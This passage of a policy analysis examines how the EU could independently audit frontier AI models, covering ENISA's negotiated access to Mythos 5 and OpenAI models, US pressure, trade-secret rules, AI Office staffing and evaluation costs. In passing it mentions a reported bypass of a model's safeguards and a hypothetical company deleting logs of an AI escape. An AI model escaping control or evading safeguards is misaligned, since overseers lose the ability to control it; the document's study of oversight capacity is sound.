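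The Commission could still try to keep the model off the European market, arguing that nobody could evaluate it. European customers would then lose access to the model because two governments disagreed about who may inspect it.

### How ENISA got access to Mythos 5

Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026 and limited access to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. According to The Decoder, the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the model without getting as far as discussing access. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided the question.

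In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, calling for ENISA to get access to the model. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a hearing because of the short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Late that month, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing, whose members may use the model only for defence.

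Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that months of argument followed over the type and scope of access. The American directive of 12 June then interrupted these discussions. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

The reasons for the directive are still disputed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Semafor, citing a single source, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding. In a statement quoted in Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*, it accepted that governments should be able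 to block unsafe models, but only through a "transparent, fair, clear" legal process. The directive letter is still unpublished, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 soon returned to general use. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, so ENISA still had to wait. In mid-July, the CNBC story *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases.

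On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. That was five months after the preview and more than three months after Anthropic's offer. Anthropic had released version 5.1 on 1 September, but ENISA did not get it. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said what safeguards ENISA is testing version 5 with.

ENISA got access through negotiation. The Commission has not said that it used its legal powers, and its spokesman credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". Article 92 gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission, not to ENISA, although The Next Web credits Article 55 and presents the case as an early example of the AI Act at work. The powers that took effect on 2 August may have made Anthropic more willing to reach an agreement, but nobody involved has said so.

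#### OpenAI's offers

OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in the spring without being asked, while the talks with Anthropic were making no progress. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA was testing it within about a week.

The contrast makes OpenAI look slightly better than it should. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the EU needed months of effort to turn OpenAI's offer into access, which it obtained in July. ENISA uses the models through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for selected partners, and France and Germany have similar arrangements. All of them depend on the continued goodwill of OpenAI and the US government.

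#### What ENISA has reported

ENISA and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the EU's institutions, used an OpenAI model to examine the code of an EU project and found four flaws. The worst was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking software vulnerabilities. The program accepted account-recovery links that had already been used, so an attacker could reuse one to reset the password and take over the account. This flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. All four have since been fixed.

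No results from Mythos 5 had appeared by mid-November. In its annual assessment, summarised in Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), ENISA calls the model a substantial advance in finding vulnerabilities. But it had not yet included AI in its rating of the threat to the EU because it was still evaluating the effect.

Using an AI model to find flaws in European software is useful, but it is not an audit of the company that made the model. An official can learn this way that an OpenAI model is good at reading code, but not whether OpenAI described its own tests honestly. That question may be harder to pursue with Anthropic, because ENISA is limited to defensive use of Mythos 5.

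#### Britain's access

Britain's tests of American models also depend on the US government. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before releasing the model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*.

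Later in September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official explaining why, "Because they're American companies". The restriction seems to have been temporary, since AISI published its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in December. But if Britain's well-funded institute has to wait until the Americans have finished testing, an EU agency can hardly expect earlier access.

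### Trade secrets and leaks

Companies also have a commercial reason to resist audits, because an evaluator may see source code, training methods and unreleased models that would be valuable to competitors.

Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it once they no longer need it. Recital 167 extends the duty of confidentiality to national security interests and classified information, which could matter for models that can carry out cyberattacks.

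The necessity test in Article 78 limits what the Commission may request, but it doesn't let a company withhold something the Commission needs. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the article favours companies, because regulators must meet a strict and undefined test of necessity while a company can often obstruct access by merely claiming confidentiality. This is a real danger if a regulator gives up easily, but a company that refused a valid request for source code or weights by claiming trade secrecy would risk a fine.

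Margoni and King (2026) read the law as balancing secrecy against transparency, with neither automatically taking priority. They stress that Article 78 is subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. One exception protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. An engineer who told the AI Office that her company had deleted the logs of an escape could rely on this exception, even if the company considered the logs secret.

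Confidentiality rules don't stop hackers from stealing what companies submit to regulators. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems and reached documents it had required from Pfizer and BioNTech on their Covid-19 vaccine. Some later appeared online, including a few that the attackers had altered to undermine trust in vaccines.

Losing the weights of a model like Mythos 5 would be more dangerous than losing a vaccine file, because a thief could use the weights to attack others. When journalists asked in the spring how the Commission would secure its access, Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no details. Companies can also point to an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to install critical security updates on critical systems. The survey figure doesn't describe the AI Office's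 computers, but an outside evaluator might well rent from such a provider.

If the EU unlawfully caused a leak of the model's weights, the company could sue it for damages under the EU treaties, but damages would not make the weights secret again. This is the best argument for running the tests on the company's servers, at least where the question doesn't require a copy of the weights, though it is a poor argument against the audit itself.

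### American pressure over EU digital rules

The American government regards many EU digital rules as trade barriers aimed at American companies, and some of them as censorship. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. On 16 December, 11 days after the Commission fined X, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral, among others.

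A week later, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, who as a European commissioner had been responsible for the Digital Services Act and had helped negotiate the AI Act. The other four worked for groups that campaign against disinformation and online hate. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of trying to coerce American platforms into suppressing American opinions. The Commission condemned the bans and said it would defend the EU's right to make its own rules.

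By late 2026 neither government had given up its basic position. In September Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. His administration does accept some testing. In June he had signed an order letting developers volunteer their most advanced models for up to a month of government vetting before release. The administration seems to object to foreign governments testing American models first, or on terms that Washington has not set.

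The EU maintains that companies selling in Europe must follow European law, and the AI Office sent its first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic despite the threats. The EU has also relaxed some of its rules. The Commission says it did this to help European companies compete, while critics suspect American pressure, and both may be right. The July 2026 amendment did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

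Several European ministers want to go further. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports on a meeting of the EU's digital ministers that followed a new essay by Amodei. Hungary had proposed requiring the leading laboratories to have independent evaluators on site, and its technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, called on the EU to push for an international agreement. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, rejected the idea that AI safety concerns only the regions that build the models.

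American pressure could affect how often the Commission uses its discretionary powers under the AI Act, even though it doesn't change what the Act allows. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because officials don't announce decisions not to send a request. Visa bans could also directly affect an audit if the weights stay in a secure room in San Francisco, because the Commission's expert would have to enter the United States to examine them.

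## What independent European audit capacity would require

Even if a Californian company opens its model to the Commission's evaluators, the Commission still needs people who can tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one, somewhere to run the tests, and questions the company has not seen. Europe has only some of what this requires.

| Input | What Europe has in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
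| Specialists in each risk area | About 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit, 60 part-time experts, several contractors | Enough permanent staff to test two new models at once |
| Engineers | A contract for test software; more recruits planned for 2027 | Pay and contracts that can compete with the industry's |
| Computing power | Public supercomputers; cloud support under contract | Time at short notice, and money for long tests of AI agents |
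| Secure premises | Test environments in preparation | Confirmation that they are ready |
| Test sets of its own | Private tests in development | A full set that no developer has seen |
| Money | EUR 9.08 million for outside help, besides the staff budget | Funding that doesn't depend on the next budget talks |
| A legal route to the model | Article 92 of the AI Act | A known case in which the Commission has used it |

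### The AI Office's staff

Most of the AI Office's employees don't test models. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June 2026 that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists five other units, one for regulation and compliance and the rest for subjects such as robotics, health and innovation.

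The safety unit doesn't seem to have grown much since June. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people at the end of July. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a late September *New York Times* article that puts the number at about 40. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 had joined the safety unit, it would have had nearly 80 people by September, so they probably went elsewhere, or ABC News described the existing team as a new one.

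The Commission plans to hire more staff. In November 2025 MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that the AI Office wanted 53 more people to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under supervision. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates about 40 openings for contract staff during 2027. Those posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists, so well under 40 of the recruits will test models. The Commission may postpone or cancel the recruitment, because the money depends on negotiations over the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

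Christoph warned in May that the Office's new duties over chatbots and other products would worsen its staff shortage.

### Why the posts are hard to fill

Pay is the obvious problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in the autumn of 2025, found salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's recent vacancy notices. EU staff pay little tax, so these salaries might well attract an academic. But technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

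The conditions put people off too. The posts for 2027 start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Applicants must be EU citizens, know a second EU language and pass the EU's standard test for contract staff. An engineer in London might have to give up a permanent job for one guaranteed year of work. The citizenship rule excludes British engineers, although many of the people with the most relevant experience work for Britain's AISI. Engineers who stay the full six years must then leave, even though by that point they know more about auditing models than almost anyone else in Brussels.

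Nationality matters in hiring even among EU citizens. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he knew of no formal rule requiring a balance between countries, only an implicit political wish for such a balance. That wish has since become more explicit in a July 2026 vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026), which refers to a list of under-represented member states.

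Hiring also takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. At least two members of the Office moved to AISI in 2025. That autumn, the Office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The Commission's description of the Office lists the adviser's post but names nobody in it.

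The Office has nevertheless recruited some strong people. It hired 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and the safety unit's early members came from Oxford University, Google and AISI. Some specialists will evidently accept lower pay for this work, but there is less reason for them to accept a slow hiring procedure and a one-year contract as well. The Commission could improve both without matching Silicon Valley's salaries.

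### Sixty part-time experts

The scientific panel gives the AI Office expertise that it could hardly afford to employ full-time. Its 60 members have experience in advanced AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and the effects of AI on society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They can advise national authorities as well as the AI Office.

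The panel's nationality rules limit who can be appointed. They favour 30 European countries, each of which may have at most three members. One expert from each would fill half the seats. At most 12 members can come from the rest of the world, including the United States and Britain.

For a typical task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. Under the Commission's rules, members receive a fee for work the AI Office requests, but the rules do not provide for a fee when members start the work themselves, such as preparing an alert about a dangerous model.

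The panel is therefore a poor substitute for staff. If every member gave 20 working days a year, the panel would supply 240 weeks of work, the equivalent of five or six full-time employees. It could help most by choosing which risks to test, reviewing methods and judging disputed results. Members can also carry out evaluations, but a professor who runs a laboratory can't easily spend four weeks on a model at short notice.

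The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, runs the panel's secretariat together with the AI Office. It also hosts the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which studies the algorithms of large online platforms. The Joint Research Centre's site in Karlsruhe handles nuclear materials, so it employs people who could judge whether a model's advice about such materials is dangerous. ENISA, which has already tested American and Chinese models, supports the Commission on cybersecurity.

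### What the Commission buys from outside

The AI Office also hires contractors. The European Commission's call for tenders, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), divides the work into six contracts worth EUR 9.08 million in total, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Cyber offence has the largest budget, EUR 2 million. Loss of control and weapons get EUR 1.8 million each, and harmful manipulation and wider social risks get EUR 1.2 million each. The remaining EUR 1.08 million is for software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

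For each type of risk, the contractor works out with the AI Office how a model could cause harm and how much risk is too much. It then develops tests that are private to the Commission, adapts public ones and briefs the Office on new developments. The Office can also order red-teaming or an uplift study, in which researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model.

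*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes the three-year contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, leads a team of six organisations that share EUR 600,000 a year. If a specialist costs EUR 150,000 a year including overheads, this pays for four people to cover all four types of weapon.

SecureBio is responsible for the biological tests (SecureBio, 2026). It will adapt existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones, and have human experts answer the same questions to give the Commission a baseline for the models. SecureBio also develops tests for CAISI in the United States, and it tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI before the model's release. This experience makes it a good choice, but it also means that the Commission depends on an American organisation that works with the companies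 the Commission supervises.

Technopolis Group, a consultancy which is working on social risks, previously helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. It therefore knows the Code well, but may be less likely to notice anything it left out.

Contracts don't entirely solve the problem of speed. Bidders were still preparing offers for this tender in August 2025, and FAR.AI announced its selection in February 2026. Now that the contracts exist, the Office can order some tests on demand, but it would need its own staff to notice a contractor's mistakes.

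### Computing power, premises and test sets

The provider can run a closed model on its own servers, so evaluators need their own computers mainly for open-weight models, simulated networks and the software that analyses their results. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte of memory, which a few well-equipped servers can hold. Europe's public supercomputers are far larger. JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips. But scientists usually apply for time on such machines well in advance, so the AI Office would need a reserved share.

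Running long tests can cost more than paying the people who conduct them. Running GPT-6 Astra 300 times on AISI's Zero Energy network costs about $129,000. If each test cost that much, testing 15 models in four risk areas would cost roughly $7.7 million a year, more than twice the yearly value of all six outside contracts. Most tests are much shorter, and the Commission could ask providers to pay to run their own models. It should settle who pays before an evaluation begins, because a company that controls the budget could also limit the number of runs.

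Secure premises matter most when evaluators hold a copy of the weights or handle dangerous biological information. The Commission was preparing secure test environments in the summer of 2026 but has not described them in detail. An outside team should try to break into them before anyone sends a model there, because companies would have more reason to trust that team's report than a promise from the Commission's spokesman.

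Private test sets take time to build and quickly lose their value, as AISI found with Zero Energy. The Commission will need to replace its tests regularly, and it can hardly do that if the contracts end in 2029 and no new ones follow.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain decided in 2023 that it needed this expertise inside government. UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that a state could not act responsibly on advanced AI without its own technical and social-science experts. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, grew quickly:

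| | EU AI Office | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Over 140, of whom over 40 in the safety unit (June 2026) | About 250, of whom about 90 technical (August 2025) |
| Starting budget | EUR 46.5 million | £100 million |
| Who can apply | EU citizens | Almost any nationality, for many technical posts |
| Outside evaluations | EUR 9.08 million over about three years | £2.3 million over five months; £19.5 million under consideration |
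| Access to models | A legal power | Voluntary agreements |

The gap in technical staff is smaller than 250 to 40, because most of AISI's staff are not technical either. If 21 to 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit can test models, AISI had roughly two to four times as many. But AISI doesn't have to investigate infringements, answer complaints or defend fines in court, so its specialists can spend more time on research and testing.

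Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Transformer that it works like a start-up within government. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and has hired senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The AI Office could copy some of this if the EU gave it special staff rules, though other parts of the Commission would no doubt ask for the same.

Even with these specialists, AISI buys in a good deal of work. UK AISI (2025) reports a £2.3 million contract for a fund that paid for outside evaluations between October 2024 and March 2025. Its parent ministry, DSIT, has also considered a £19.5 million agreement for outside tests, research and studies with human participants, more than twice the value of the EU's six contracts. *DSIT's Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* records a much smaller purchase, a review by SaferAI of Paris for about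 £63,500. SaferAI also belongs to the EU's weapons consortium, so the UK and the EU already share a supplier.

AISI has had better access in practice than the EU, although companies can refuse to give it. AISI evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, when the Commission had no power to demand such an evaluation. AISI's trouble getting the newest American models in September 2026 shows that past access does little to secure future access if Washington objects. The Commission has a stronger legal position than AISI but much less experience of using it.

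### How many evaluators the work needs

A rough estimate starts with the number of models. The AI Office sent its safety questions to about ten companies, so 15 new models a year allows for one or two from each. Suppose two evaluators spend four weeks, the Code of Practice's usual minimum for outside tests, on each of the Code's four compulsory risks:

15 models × 4 risks × 2 evaluators × 4 weeks = 480 weeks of work

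The work would take about 11 full-time staff, assuming each works 44 weeks a year. The AI Office could manage this now if 25 people in the safety unit can test models and spend half their time on it, which would equal 12 or 13 full-time staff.

But developers don't release models at even intervals. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models two days apart, and testing both at once would take 16 evaluators for four weeks. Evaluators also can't easily switch subjects, since a virologist is little help with tests on a simulated computer network. With 11 evaluators for four risks, the Office would have fewer than three per risk, and one resignation could halt part of the work.

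The estimate rises quickly with more ambitious assumptions. In this table, each row includes the work in the rows above it:

| What the evaluators do | Weeks of work a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Test each new model once | 480 | 11 |
| Repeat the tests in half the time after each of two updates | 960 | 22 |
| Place a team of six inside each of five companies for 17 weeks | 1,470 | 33 |
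| Add one engineer, analyst or security specialist per evaluator | 2,940 | 67 |

The third row assumes each team is the same size as Apollo Research's pilot team at OpenAI and stays about as long. Embedding teams at five companies for part of the year takes slightly more work than testing all 15 models once. Keeping the teams there all year would take 30 full-time people instead of about 12. The Office would therefore have to be selective, perhaps sending a team only where ordinary tests or an incident had raised a serious question.

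The last row is the least certain because a team may need less support if it buys ready-made software and more if it builds realistic networks.

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models, including testing them, according to Christoph. If 67 people handled the evaluations, 93 would remain to read companies' risk reports, investigate incidents and complaints, draft requests and defend decisions in court. If the number of models doubled by 2030 while the embedded teams stayed the same, the evaluations would need about 110 people, leaving 50 for the other work. So 160 looks reasonable for a regulator that wants to do its own testing, and rather generous for one that plans to review tests done by others. In December 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had asked for at least 200 people across the safety and compliance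 units.

### A central laboratory, a network or private evaluators

Europe could organise the work in three ways:

| | Central EU laboratory | Network of national institutes | Accredited private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High from the start | High if countries duplicate work | Lower at first; rises with each test |
| Speed | Slow to build, then fast | Depends on agreements between countries | Fast once contracts exist |
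| Expertise | Broad, if it can recruit | Strong in some countries, thin in others | Strong, but from a small pool |
| Independence | Free of company money, but close to the Commission | Free of company money, but close to national governments | Depends on who chooses and pays |

A central laboratory with the estimated 67 staff would cost about EUR 10 million a year in staff costs, at EUR 150,000 each. It could keep private tests secret more easily than a dozen institutes could, and its staff would remember what a company had said two years earlier. But if it hired under the same rules as the AI Office, it would have the same vacancies. To avoid this, the EU would have to let it offer longer contracts and higher pay and hire non-EU citizens, which could take years to negotiate.

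A network could start with existing institutions. France set up its evaluation institute, INESIA, in February 2025, according to Glacis' *France's Implementation Status*. INESIA coordinates existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* notes that France was also the first EU member state to join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that Germany's central authority for the AI Act is instead a regulator, the Federal Network Agency, which also covers telecommunications and energy, while the financial regulator BaFin is responsible for AI in financial services. These regulators supervise companies, which requires different skills from red-teaming the companies' models.

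If all 27 member states built teams of 11, they would employ 297 people to do much the same work. A network makes sense only if countries divide the subjects, with one specialising in cyber offence, for example, and another in biology. They would also need a rule for conflicts of interest. The French institute should not lead an evaluation of Mistral, and it might face pressure at home when it tests Mistral's competitors.

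Private evaluators are the quickest option because some already have tests and staff. Brundage and colleagues' estimates imply that 15 audits a year would cost $4.5 million to $9 million even at their lowest level of assurance, which isn't much less than the cost of the laboratory's staff. An accreditation scheme would also need somebody able to judge the evaluators. If the same few organisations write tests for Brussels, London and Washington, they may all miss the same danger.

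The best arrangement is probably a permanent central team of about 30 people that chooses what to test, keeps the private test sets and checks the results, with national institutes and contractors doing specialised work. The Commission is already moving roughly in this direction, as Article 92 allows. But the team has to be good enough to overrule a contractor, or the Commission will in effect have outsourced its judgement.

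### The case against building more

Europe might spend this money repeating tests that British and American institutes have already done. *Looking ahead* (2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, suggests that the AI Office and AISI could avoid some of this by developing common measures, agreeing on who evaluates what, and meeting regularly to interpret the results. They could also share information about incidents while keeping confidential or sensitive work separate. AISI and other institutes already ran a joint exercise on AI agents in July 2025.

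This is a strong argument for asking for the plans of the original before building a second Zero Energy, but a weaker one for relying on AISI's results. *Looking ahead* notes that AISI handles companies' proprietary information, while the AI Office is a regulator. A company that volunteers a model to AISI may stop doing so if the findings could lead to a fine in Brussels. The American government can also delay access for both AISI and the AI Office. And when the official suspects that a company has broken European law, she may need an answer to a question that AISI had no reason to investigate.

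Cost is another objection. At EUR 150,000 each, 160 staff would cost EUR 24 million a year before computers and contracts, and hiring skilled engineers in Brussels would leave fewer for European hospitals, universities and start-ups. Whether that is too much depends on what the evaluations prevent, which nobody can estimate well. A cheaper first step would be to test fewer models more thoroughly. Six evaluators could test three flagship models for all four risks, with two people spending eight weeks on each risk in each model. This would take 192 of the 264 person-weeks they have in a year. The Commission would learn from this where more staff would help.

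Others argue that Europe should first build advanced models of its own. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act News* reports that the Commission has selected a consortium called EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, to develop an open-source frontier model. People learn how training goes wrong by training models, so more European developers would mean more potential auditors who had never worked for American AI companies. But Europeans already use American and Chinese models, and a European alternative won't help an official who has to assess one of those next month.

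The consortium also creates a new problem for the Commission as an auditor. If the Commission orders the Californian company to restrict its model, the company can point out that the Commission is backing a competitor. Evaluators who don't depend on the officials responsible for EUROPA could answer that complaint better. They may be hard to recruit, because Domyn will be looking for the same engineers and isn't bound by the EU's six-year limit on contracts.
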